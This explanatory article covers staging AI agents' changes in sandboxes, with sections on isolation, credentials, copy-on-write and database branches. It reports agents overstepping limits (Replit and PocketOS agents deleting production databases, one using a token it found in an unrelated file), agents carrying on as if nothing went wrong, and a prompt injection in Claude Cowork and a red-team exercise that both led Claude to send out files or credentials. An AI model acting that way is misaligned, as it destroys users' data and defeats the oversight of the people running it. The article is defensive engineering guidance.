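# Staging AI agents' changes in a sandbox before they reach production systems

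## What it means to stage an agent's changes

Staging an AI agent's changes means letting the agent prepare changes to a computer system without letting it make them. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading their results. Under staging, it produces copies, drafts and plans inside a sandbox, an isolated environment built to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. People then decide, either case by case or through a rule agreed on beforehand, which of these reach production, the live systems and data that users depend on.

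The idea comes from ordinary software practice. Teams have long tested new releases in a staging environment, a copy of the production system, before installing them for customers. Version control programs such as Git record versions of files, so that a colleague can compare a new version with the current one before accepting it. Database transactions group several changes so that either all or none take effect. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described the saga, for long business processes that no single transaction could cover. Each step in a saga has a second action that compensates for it if a later step fails. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) traces its classification of agent actions to that work. *GoEX* (2024) was an early proposal to let users undo actions that a language model generates, and *Parallax* (2026) cites database transaction logs as a precedent for taking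 a snapshot before an agent does anything destructive.

### From text to tool calls

A language model produces only text. To act, it needs a harness, a program that describes the available tools to the model and runs the ones it calls. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle for coding agents. The harness sends the user's request to the model, which outputs a tool call, a structured request to run one command or use one service. The harness executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then outputs the next call. A session can run for hundreds of rounds. Agents on a user's own machine run with that user's privileges, so the model's commands can do anything the user's own commands could.

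An agent's wrong call to a production system has already taken effect by the time the result comes back, whereas a wrong answer in a chat does no harm until somebody relies on it. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway. Nobody had asked for a deletion. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, customers lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect cars. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the agent was working on a task in a staging environment when it hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it.

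Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, and analysed the impact of the 207 with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, with total data loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, which shows that an agent's own account of its work is a poor check on it. People report failures more readily than uneventful use, so these figures describe reported harm, not how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

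### Four safeguards that people confuse

Isolation limits what an action can touch. Staging delays the action's effect, and approval determines whether it may take effect. Rollback repairs damage by returning the system to an earlier recorded state. A product that offers only one of these can easily look as if it offers all four.

A sandbox does not protect what is inside it. The cases that Zhong and colleagues collected include agents that deleted project files they had permission to write, and agents that leaked credentials the sandbox shared with them. But a stricter sandbox can block test suites and builds, and users who tire of the interruptions switch it off.

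Staging delays only the changes that pass through it. Railway already had a dashboard that collected changes for review before they shipped, and it held deletions for 48 hours. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the PocketOS deletion, Abdelwahab explains how the agent bypassed both. The agent found an access token for the whole account on the user's machine and called an older API that deleted the storage volume immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to that API. Techzine reported that months of data could not be fully recovered, but Railway says it recovered the database, and Tom's Hardware carries the founder's post confirming this.

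Approval is a useful safeguard only if the approver can see what a change will do. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes a night in February 2026 when a coding agent was deleting duplicate cloud resources for him. The agent said it would finish with "terraform destroy". Terraform creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a stored record of what it manages. The agent's reasoning sounded right to Grigorev, because Terraform had created the duplicates, and he let the command run. He had not noticed the agent replacing the record with an older one that listed the live infrastructure of his course platform, and the command deleted all of it. Fortune (2026) traces the confusion to a setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev had seen only the agent's one-sentence explanation, whereas a list of the resources due for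 deletion would have named the database.

Rollback needs a record that survives the accident. Grigorev's automated snapshots disappeared along with the database, and he got his data back only because Amazon's support staff found a snapshot he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. Even a perfect snapshot cannot undo all harm. *MMLA* (2026), which proposes a learning architecture, points out that rollback can restore a declared digital state but cannot automatically undo a disclosure, a transaction or a human decision that a tool call has already caused.

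Each safeguard covers a gap in another. Isolation keeps an agent from bypassing staging, for example with a stray token like the one at PocketOS. Staging gives the approver a finished change to read, rather than an announcement like the one Grigorev had. Rollback is for undoing mistakes that everyone missed.

### From draft to verification

What the agent hands over is a proposed change: a change written down exactly enough for someone to inspect and apply it, but not yet applied to production. It can take three forms:

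- A drafted change is an edited copy of a file or a new script. The reviewer usually sees it as a diff, a display of the differences between the present state and the proposed one.
- A provisional record is an entry in a database or business system that carries the status "draft", such as an invoice nobody has issued yet. It has no force until someone approves it.
- A change plan lists what would be created, altered or deleted, and in what order. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, treat such a plan as a contract. It should also name the conditions that must still hold afterwards, the commands that will check them, the points to which one can roll back and the risky operations.

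Suppose an online shop's orders database accepts at most 100 connections at once, so at busy hours further requests wait until they time out. The shop asks an agent to raise the limit to 300, add an index (a lookup structure that lets the database find rows without reading a whole table) and tell the support team. With staging, the task has six steps.

1. Draft. The agent edits a copy of the configuration file in the sandbox, changing 100 to 300, and writes a script that creates the index. It enters the notice to the support team as a provisional record. Its change plan puts the index first, the limit second and the notice last.
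2. Test. The harness applies both changes in the staging environment, where a test program opens 300 connections and times some typical order queries. The agent reads the results and corrects its draft.
3. Inspect. A database administrator reads the diff, the plan and the test results.
4. Promote. The administrator approves this exact version. A release service, which holds the production password and does not take orders from the agent, fetches the approved version from the sandbox.
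5. Apply. The release service creates the index and raises the limit on the live database. Each change now reaches its commit, the moment at which an effect becomes lasting or visible to others.
6. Verify. Monitoring software reads the limit back from the live database, checks that the index exists and counts time-outs through the next busy period. If the numbers are good, the notice leaves the effect outbox, a queue that holds messages and outside calls until somebody or something has checked the task. If they are bad, the administrator restores the old limit and drops the index.

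The agent drafts and corrects its changes, but does nothing after that. Zhong and colleagues built the same division into YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. The agent can neither commit nor abort its own changes. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three common arrangements for human oversight. Some systems ask before every consequential action, some let the agent act and show the results before committing them, and some halt only when a warning sign appears. Staging suits the second arrangement because the administrator can read the actual changes before they are committed.

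The arrangement most easily fails unnoticed at promotion. When a person merges a code change on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code, that person has typically both approved the change and supplied the credential that authorises it. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for human approvals in agent workflows, points out that an agent's process may hold the credential while a human reads the diff somewhere else, so the merge can go ahead without the approval. It proposes storing every approval in a ledger that allows additions but no edits. A separate component would hold the credential and check the pending action against the ledger before carrying it out. In the shop, that component is the release service.

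*Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for tool-using agents, states the conditions for a commit formally:

$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \land \text{staged}(E) \land \text{recoverable}(W, D)$$

Here T is the transaction, the set of changes that belong to one task. C_t stands for the constraints at that moment: what the user currently wants, what authority the agent has, and what policy allows. E stands for effects on the outside world, and W and D together stand for the local state the system can restore. For the orders database, the formula requires that 300 is still the number the shop wants and is entitled to set, that the notice has not gone out, and that somebody has kept the old configuration. The arrow runs only one way, so the administrator may still refuse even when all three conditions hold.

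### Which actions repay the cost

Staging takes time, storage and a reviewer's attention, and many of an agent's actions are not worth it. Whether to stage an action depends partly on whether anyone can reverse it and how widely its effects would spread.

Zhai and colleagues divide actions into four classes of reversibility. Reading a file or querying a database changes nothing. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting the file exactly undoes it. Sending an email or booking a ticket is compensable, meaning that nothing restores the earlier state but a further action, such as a correction or a cancellation with a fee, leaves things acceptable. Settling a payment, or deleting unique data with no backup, is irreversible. They call the first class "idempotent", which is a loose use of the word, since setting the limit to 300 twice is idempotent in the usual sense and still changes the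 database. They conclude that a better model does not remove the cost of compensation once the agent has acted. Only different tools, or an order of work that leaves the irreversible steps until late, can remove it.

Whether an action counts as reversible depends partly on how the system runs it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) counts a file write as reversible if it goes through a buffer that can discard it, and as irreversible if it goes straight to disk. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for several agents working at once, requires each tool to prepare its own undo before it runs. For example, a tool that drops a database must first save the structure and the rows, because they can't be reconstructed from the drop command. By this standard, the shop can make the new connection limit reversible by keeping the old file, although restoring that file wouldn't recover any orders lost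 while a bad setting was live.

Fu and colleagues divide an agent's reach into three tiers of permission: read-only access, editing inside a sandbox, and full access, which includes networks, credentials and deployment. The last tier is worth splitting because it combines the company's own production systems with other people's inboxes and bank accounts.

| Kind of action | In the orders example | Can anyone reverse it? | Does staging pay? |
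|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up the current limit and the slow queries | Nothing to reverse, unless the data is secret | No. Restrict what the agent can read |
| Edit in a copy | Change 100 to 300 in the sandbox | Yes, by discarding the copy | The copy is the staging. Review once, at the end |
| Change production | Raise the live limit, create the index | Usually, if someone saved the earlier state | Yes |
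| Act on outsiders (people or services beyond the system) | Send the notice to the support team | No. At best a correction follows | Yes, and here it matters most |

Reading can cause harm that staging can't prevent. Secret leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues analysed, and once an agent has read a password, a later review can't undo that. Protection against this has to come from isolation.

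When an agent is only editing a copy, asking the user for approval too often is a mistake. Automatic approval contributed to the misuse in 80 of the 290 reports, and Zhong and colleagues attribute its use to the number of prompts users would otherwise have to answer. Reviewing the finished work all at once seems to have little downside. On 112 routine tasks, agents working in YoloFS matched the baseline success rate of 99% and interrupted the user less often.

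Staging is ordinarily used for changes to production, and it is easier to justify when more people depend on the system. The case is strongest for actions that affect outsiders, because little can be done to undo them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that rollback of any kind was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments was rarer still. Holding the support notice until the database has passed its checks causes the shop a short delay. Staging is more disruptive when the agent needs an outsider's reply before it can continue, as when a payment must clear before the next step.

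## Keeping the sandbox separate from production

Staging protects production only while the agent has no other way to reach it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code from an agent can use any files, credentials and network connections available in its environment. A sandbox has to limit all of these, along with the processes the agent can start, because a gap in one limit can let the agent get around another. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced a sandbox for the coding agent Claude Code, explains that an agent with no network limits could send the user's private keys to a stranger, and one with no file limits could break out of the sandbox and gain network access.

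### Files

Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands write only inside the folder where the user is working. The operating system enforces this limit, through a feature called Seatbelt on macOS and a program called bubblewrap on Linux, so it also applies to any program a command starts. A command that tries to change a file elsewhere fails, regardless of why it was run.

The limits on reading are much looser. By default, the same commands can read the entire computer except for certain blocked folders, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. This is convenient because programming uses tools and libraries from all over the disk, but it also exposes saved passwords. Users can block their home folder except for the project inside it, but that may not be enough, because projects often contain secrets too. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists files to remove before giving an agent even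 a read-only copy, including the ".env" files where developers keep database passwords and the files that hold sign-in details for the large cloud providers.

Write access can also cause trouble after the session ends. If the agent edits a file that the user's shell runs at startup, the edited code later runs outside the sandbox with the user's full privileges. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which wraps the whole agent, blocks writes to several such files, including the scripts that Git runs automatically. On Linux it determines which paths to block only at launch, so a repository that the agent creates later isn't protected in this way. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends that, after an unattended run, users review everything that stayed writable.

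For the orders database, the agent needs a copy of the configuration file and a folder for the index script. It doesn't need the administrator's home folder, and the copy of the project should not include the live database's password. An agent can also work on a layered copy, which keeps its edits separate from the originals but does not hide secrets.

### Processes

Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, for access to disk, memory and network. Isolation techniques differ mainly in how much of the kernel the sandbox shares with the host, the machine it runs on.

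With operating-system restrictions such as Seatbelt, the agent's commands run on the host under rules about what they can access. A container gives the commands their own view of files, processes and network, but their requests still go straight to the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let them escape. gVisor intercepts those requests and handles most of them itself. A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on top of a hypervisor, the program that divides the hardware among virtual machines. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that leave out most of the simulated devices. One of them, Firecracker, starts in under 125 milliseconds.

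| Technique | Shared with the host | What could let the agent out | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Kernel and files, subject to rules | A kernel flaw or an overly generous rule | Very low |
| Container | Kernel, and any folders the user connects | A kernel flaw or a careless setup | Low |
| Container with gVisor | Kernel, but mostly behind gVisor's own layer | A flaw in gVisor, then one in the kernel | Almost none for pure computation; up to 200 times slower for programs that constantly open and close files |
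| Small virtual machine | Hardware, through the hypervisor, and any connected folders | A flaw in the hypervisor or its simulated devices | Higher, since each one runs its own kernel |

The comparison and the speed figures come from Anthropic, which cautions that a virtual machine is not automatically safer than gVisor, because hypervisors have flaws too.

A strong sandbox is little use if part of the agent runs outside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but the agent's file-editing tools follow separate permission rules. MCP servers, add-on programs that give an agent more tools, run on the host outside the sandbox's restrictions. Anthropic therefore does not consider the built-in sandbox sufficient for unattended work and recommends putting the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or the runtime.

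Commands can also end up running outside the sandbox. If a required program is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. When a command fails because of the sandbox's limits, Claude Code may prompt the user to allow it to run outside the sandbox. Administrators can turn off both behaviours, and should if the company relies on the sandbox to protect production. In 2026, agents under test reached live systems because people had misconfigured the environments meant to contain them.

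Stronger isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor, a drawback that customers notice late. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders a user has chosen. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that when corporate security teams assessed Cowork, they found that their monitoring software couldn't observe activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but concedes that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

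### Network

In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards connections to approved domains. When a command tries to connect to a new domain, the proxy holds the connection until the user decides whether to allow it.

The agent can still send anything it can read to a domain on the approved list. The standard proxy checks the destination's name but does not decrypt the traffic, so it can't distinguish downloading a page from uploading a customer list. Some programs can also disguise a connection's destination. A company can install a stricter proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but it must then manage the certificates this requires.

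An outsider reported a flaw in Claude Cowork that showed Anthropic how much one approved domain can permit. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function. The proxy now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token, and Anthropic now regards approving a domain as granting every function available there. Anthropic also reports that the proxy, which its own engineers had written, failed while the hypervisors and other established components were dependable.

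How well a network limit protects production depends on how the agent would reach it. The shop's live database has its own address, so a firewall can block the sandbox from it. A cloud provider's control service is harder to block because the same address often serves both staging and production. If the agent is allowed to call the service for staging, network rules can't easily block its calls for production.

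### Two products compared

Before it had a sandbox, Claude Code asked permission for nearly every command and edit. With the sandbox on, commands that stay within its limits can run without a prompt, and the user is alerted only to attempts to go beyond them. Anthropic found that this cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Fewer prompts should help, since people who approve requests all day stop reading them. But the figure comes from the product's maker and covers only the number of prompts, so it doesn't establish whether accidents also fell.

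*Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, more explicitly separates the sandbox mode, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. The settings are independent. Under one policy, Codex asks before leaving the sandbox, and under another it never asks. OpenAI also offers a mode with no sandbox. A user who combines that mode with the policy of never asking removes both protections, even though each setting may have seemed reasonable on its own.

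The cloud versions of Codex and Claude Code treat secrets differently. In Codex, setup scripts run first, with internet access and any secrets they need to install software. OpenAI's system removes the secrets before the agent starts, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that the agent works offline unless the user allows it to connect. Claude Code on the web keeps the user's GitHub credential in a proxy outside the sandbox and gives the agent a limited credential that only this proxy accepts. The proxy checks what the agent is trying to send, including whether it is going to the permitted branch (a separate line of versions), and only then attaches the real credential.

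The Codex arrangement is simpler to reason about, because the agent can't misuse a secret that is no longer there. But it is less useful when the agent has to sign in to something partway through its work, such as the shop's staging database. A proxy allows such sign-ins if someone has written rules for what it may let through.

### Credentials

A sandbox that holds a valid production password or token does not contain the actions that credential permits, however good its isolation is otherwise. The agent can take those actions in production without escaping the sandbox.

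Credentials get into sandboxes through files where developers saved and forgot them, and through environment variables, which are settings that every program inherits from the one that started it. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a wrapper that starts the agent after removing inherited variables that look like credentials, such as those for Amazon's cloud and GitHub. According to the guide, a secret saved in the project folder is still exposed because the agent's file-reading tool can open it.

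Training the model to be careful is not an adequate substitute for separating the sandbox from production. In a planned exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into running a prompt that, among routine setup steps, told Claude Code to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped this.

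Anthropic recommends keeping credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox, which adds them to the agent's outgoing requests. The agent never sees the credentials, so it can't leak them, but it can still use them. If the proxy attaches a production token to every request the agent sends, the agent has all the access to production that the token grants. To protect production, the proxy must also block actions the agent shouldn't take.

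#### Replit, July 2025

In an early public case, the agent's development work and the live application used the same database, so the agent needed no stray token to reach production data. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was nine days into building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a company that hosts such projects. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* (2025) reports that the agent deleted the production database anyway. By the agent's count, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could reverse the deletion.

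Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this should never be possible. Over the following weekend, Replit began giving projects separate databases for development and production. Masad also pointed to a one-click restore function. The separate databases keep live data where development work does not ordinarily touch it, whereas Lemkin's freeze had been an instruction to the model.

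#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS had a separate staging environment, and the agent was working in it. The founder, Crane, gave the most detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the day after the deletion, before he had his data back. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know it could do anything else. The agent used it to send Railway one request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the production database. Railway did not require confirmation. By Crane's count, the database and its backups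 were gone nine seconds later.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms the main events, from the stray token to the immediate deletion. The details about the credential mismatch, the unrelated file and the token's original purpose come from Crane. He also says that both Cursor's built-in instructions and his own project rules prohibited destructive commands. His post quotes the agent listing the rules it broke, but the agent wrote that list afterwards, in answer to his question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

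Crane and Abdelwahab disagreed about the backups. Crane wrote, citing Railway's documentation, that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume. He said the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab replied that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site even if a customer doesn't ask for them.

PocketOS ran on the old copy in the meantime, while Crane helped customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Then he reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. Both men told ABC News that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of that contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). A Railway spokeswoman told Chandler that the delay happened because a support engineer had assumed somebody was already working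 on the ticket (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).

Process isolation would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent sent an ordinary web request. A file boundary would have prevented it only if it had stopped the agent from reading the token. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, lets an agent read most of the computer by default. Blocking Railway's control service would also have prevented the deletion, but it might have blocked legitimate work on staging.

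Limiting Crane's token to one environment would not necessarily have protected the production database. Railway's *Public API* describes project tokens that work in only one environment, and one made for staging should not have been able to delete a production volume. But Crane's token was for managing domains, presumably including those of the live service, so it would have needed access to production. By his account, Railway's tokens did not distinguish between changing a domain and deleting a volume, so a token limited to production could still have deleted the database. The safest course was to keep the token off any machine where the agent could read files.

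### Separate identities for drafting and applying

The agent that drafts a change and the program that applies it should sign in as different users, with different permissions. Cloudflare's *Securing non-human identities* distinguishes who is acting, what proves it, and what that party may do, which are easy to confuse when a single token covers all three. When an agent uses an employee's token, it gets all the employee's permissions, and its actions are logged as the employee's. If something goes wrong, the company can't cut off the agent's access without cutting off the employee's too.

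In the shop, the agent signs in under its own name. It can change anything in the staging database. Its login to the live database is read-only and covers only the settings and performance statistics it needs to find the current limit and the slow queries. The release service, which runs no language model, signs in under a different name and has permission to change the limit and create the index.

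Even this identity may have more permissions than the task needs. In a PostgreSQL database, normally only a table's owner or an administrator can add an index to it, and either can also delete the table. The shop can't grant one permission without the other, so it has to rely on the release service to run only the approved script.

Short-lived tokens reduce the danger from forgotten copies. Claude Cowork gives each virtual machine a limited token for one session, and an administrator can revoke it without affecting the user's own access. Railway's MCP server also issues short-lived tokens, so none has to be stored on disk, and it has the user choose which projects they cover. At PocketOS, expiry would have helped only if the old token had expired before the agent found it, because the agent needed a working token for only seconds.

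The provider determines how narrow a token can be. Crane complained that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab answered that Railway has four levels of access, from the whole account down to a single environment, but admitted that the process for creating a token steered people towards more access than they needed. These levels limit where a token works, but not necessarily what it can do there. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, on the company's forum, dimau asked for a read-only token to give an agent, and the pinned answer was that Railway has none.

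### Limits in the service itself

A limit that the service enforces applies no matter which program sends the request. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, however, covered only those made through its dashboard, and this gap had already hurt another customer. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, a user asked for help recovering a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent because it had gone through the API.

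Railway has closed that gap and extended the delay to the backups. It also enforces some permissions across every route. Railway's *Access groups* describes rules that determine which projects a person can see, whether they use the dashboard, the command line or agent tools.

Crane wanted providers to go further and require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions was typing the name of the volume, which would slow down a person, but an agent can do that too. Another was a code sent to somebody's phone, which is better as long as the agent can't read the messages on that phone.

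A provider can delay only the actions it handles. Another Railway customer, who lost data to a command run inside the database, asked for the kind of rescue PocketOS had received. The reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that the cases were very different because PocketOS had lost a volume, which Railway itself manages. Railway's updates of May 15, 2026 listed point-in-time recovery for PostgreSQL, which can return a database to its state just before such a command. The 48-hour delay wouldn't help the shop if the agent had a login that could delete tables, so the live database's own permissions have to limit the agent to read-only access.

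## Drafting changes in copies of files and databases

An agent that can only read production needs somewhere else to make its changes. Copying the full system for every task would take time and storage, and the agent would leave most of the copy unchanged. With copy-on-write, the agent works in what looks like a complete copy, but the computer stores only the parts the agent alters.

### How copy-on-write works

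In the shop, the agent's edit to the configuration file goes through these steps:

1. The file system places an empty layer over the original files, which the sandbox cannot write to. This copies nothing, so it is quick however many files there are.
2. The agent opens the configuration file. The file system looks in the layer, finds nothing there and supplies the original.
3. The agent changes 100 to 300. The file system copies the file into the layer and alters the copy. The agent now reads 300, while every program outside the sandbox still reads 100.
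4. The agent deletes an outdated script. The file system puts a marker in the layer that hides the script from the agent, and the original stays where it was.
5. The agent finishes. The layer holds whatever the agent added, changed or deleted. Comparing it with the originals gives the proposed change, and throwing it away cancels the task.

The layer also collects log files, caches and anything else the agent's commands wrote, so somebody has to decide which of its contents belong in the proposal.

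Some systems copy a whole file the first time it is written to, and others copy only the affected blocks, typically 4 to 64 kilobytes each. The difference doesn't matter for a configuration file, but in a database file of several gigabytes, changing one row could mean copying the whole file. *DeltaBox* (2026), a design for sandboxes that can return to earlier states, notes that on ext4, a common Linux file system, the first write duplicates the whole file. Copying blocks saves storage but doesn't show a reviewer which lines or rows changed.

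Layers can also be stacked, with each new draft starting from an earlier one. Reading an unchanged file may then require searching every layer. *TClone* (2026) measured such reads slowing from about 1.3 milliseconds to 5.7 milliseconds as the stack grew to 50 layers. YoloFS, the file system built by Zhong and colleagues, avoids this by keeping all staged files in one flat store. It also records each command's changes separately, so a user can trace an unwanted edit to the command that made it. If the agent returns to an earlier snapshot, YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in its history, while a rollback in the older file system ZFS discards them, along with the evidence of what went wrong.

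### Branches and pull requests

Programmers already draft code this way in Git. The agent works on a branch that starts from the current code and saves each version as a commit. These commits don't change anything in production. When the draft is ready, the agent opens a pull request, which asks the code's owners to merge the branch into the main branch. GitHub shows them the diff, the discussion and the results of automatic tests.

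The shop's pull request would contain one changed line in the configuration file and one new script for the index. If the administrator merges it, the main line records 300 as the approved limit, but the live database keeps its limit of 100 until the release service applies the change. Reviewers should know whether their company's software installs every new version of the main line automatically, because merging then also promotes the change to production.

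Git records only the files it has been told to track, but an agent's commands also install packages and edit settings elsewhere on the machine, as Wang and Zheng point out in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026). This is partly an advantage when the agent proposes a change, because the reviewer reads only the source files. But if the agent's test passed only because of a package it had installed, the pull request won't show that. Git can also give each agent a separate working folder, called a worktree. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), worktrees duplicate every file whether or not an agent will change it, and they suit text much better than large binary files such as database snapshots.

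### BranchFS

Wang and Zheng built BranchFS, a copy-on-write file system for Linux, for agents that try several solutions at once and keep the one that works. It captures changes to untracked files too, and users don't need administrator rights to run it. Each attempt has a life cycle of three phases:

- Fork. BranchFS creates several branches from one parent folder, each with its own empty layer. The parent becomes read-only for as long as the branches exist.
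- Explore. The agents work at the same time, and none can see or alter another's files.
- Commit or abort. A branch that succeeds commits: BranchFS applies its deletions to the parent and then copies in the changed files. A branch that fails aborts, which discards its layer and leaves the other branches alone.

In BranchFS, the first branch to commit raises a counter on the parent. This invalidates all the other branches, because they started from a state that no longer exists. BranchFS therefore never has to merge two drafts, but it also can't combine them, even if they changed different files.

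BranchFS created a branch in under 350 microseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Commits took 317 microseconds for one kilobyte of changes, 514 for 100 kilobytes and 2.1 milliseconds for a megabyte. These are medians of ten runs on a single modest computer, but they are far below the 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds that one call to a language model takes. BranchFS slows reading more, to 19% of the ordinary speed for a large file, or 82% in a mode that gives programs direct access to unmodified files.

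In BranchFS, a branch that passes its test commits itself without review, which suits competing attempts at a task but not changes to production. However, branches can be nested, and each commits only to its immediate parent. An organization could therefore let its agents commit to a parent branch inside the sandbox and reserve the final commit for the release service. It would have to block the agents' access to BranchFS's controls, because a program can trigger a commit through a control file in the file system.

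In BranchFS, a link to an absolute path outside the branch leads to the real file, so an edit through that link could escape the draft. BranchFS isolates only files, not messages or other outside effects.

### A transactional sandbox and its tests

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, applied the idea of a database transaction to single commands. A program checks each command against a policy before running it. It runs read-only commands, such as listing a folder, directly. It blocks commands on a list of destructive ones, such as formatting a disk. Before running any other command, such as installing a package, it copies the project folder. If the command reports an error, the program restores the copy. If the command reports success, the program deletes the copy and the change stands.

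Yan made 20 attempts in each of four categories, and all 80 went as intended. The sandbox ran the harmless commands, blocked the destructive ones, undid the failures and kept the valid changes. These results are weaker than they look because the attempts came from only ten scenarios and the blocked commands were already on the list. The model that issued the commands also had only about 26 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial coding agents.

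Yan's reported overhead of 14.5% is also wrong. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 39%. The prototype spent most of the extra time making a full copy of a 250-megabyte folder, where a copy-on-write system would make an empty layer.

More seriously for staging, the sandbox relies on the command's own report of success. Commands can do the wrong thing without an error. The "terraform destroy" that deleted Grigorev's course platform did what it was supposed to do, and a script that emptied the orders table would also report success. In both cases, Yan's sandbox would keep the result and delete the copy that could have undone it. The sandbox usefully protects against commands that break halfway, but a reviewer still needs to see the other commands before they take effect.

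### Branches of a whole database

Inside a database transaction, an agent can alter rows, look at the result and cancel the change. Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026) explain in *BranchBench* why transactions are a poor way to hold a draft. Transactions are for short pieces of work, and one that stays open for hours forces the database to keep old versions of rows that it would otherwise clear away. A transaction also has no lasting name that a reviewer could use to find it, and an agent can't keep two alternatives side by side to compare them.

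A database branch is a writable copy of the entire database at one moment, made by copy-on-write. Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, describes its version in *Which Postgres platforms support branching a database like Git?* A new branch is only a pointer to its parent's state. As the agent writes, Neon stores the pages that change (a page is the small unit in which PostgreSQL keeps its data). Each branch has its own computing power and connection address, so a team can give the agent the branch's address and withhold the live one.

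Ang and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that adds loyalty tiers to a customer table. The agent adds a column in one branch, then creates a second branch from the first and fills in the column there. When almost every customer ends up in the lowest tier in tests, the agent goes back to the first branch, where the column already exists, and fills it in using different thresholds.

A branch may expose more data than the agent needs. In the shop, the agent's login to the live database covers only settings and performance statistics. A branch of that database would give it access to every customer's name and address, unless someone removes them first. Other people may see the draft too. Databricks' *Manage branches* says that anyone with permission to use a project can list and view its branches, while creating or deleting one requires permission to manage the project.

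Copying a database also copies its triggers, which are code the database runs automatically when data changes. A trigger in a branch alters only the branch's data, but if it contacts an outside service, it may do so from the branch as well. Copying can also duplicate standing connections. Neon warns that branching a database that subscribes to another database's changes duplicates the subscription.

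Counters are copied too. If the last order in production is number 50,000, the branch and production will each assign number 50,001 to a different order. Each database checks that order numbers are unique only among its own orders, so neither detects the conflict until someone tries to combine them.

Neon's console sets a new branch to be deleted after one day by default. The user can choose one hour or seven days instead, or turn expiry off. Neon intends expiry to clear away test environments that nobody would otherwise delete. It is less convenient for a branch that holds proposed changes awaiting review, because one created on Friday afternoon with the default setting is gone when the administrator comes in on Monday.

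#### Getting a change out of a branch

Many branchable databases can't merge a branch back. In the comparison by Ang and colleagues, Neon could neither merge branches nor list the differences between them. Only Dolt, a database modelled on Git, fully supported both. Dolt labels each part of its data with a code computed from the contents, so it can skip identical parts when it compares two branches.

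A Neon branch therefore can't serve as the proposed change. The agent has to save the script that made the changes in the branch, and the release service runs that script on the live database. This suits the shop's index, because the script will still exist on Monday and is only one line for the administrator to read.

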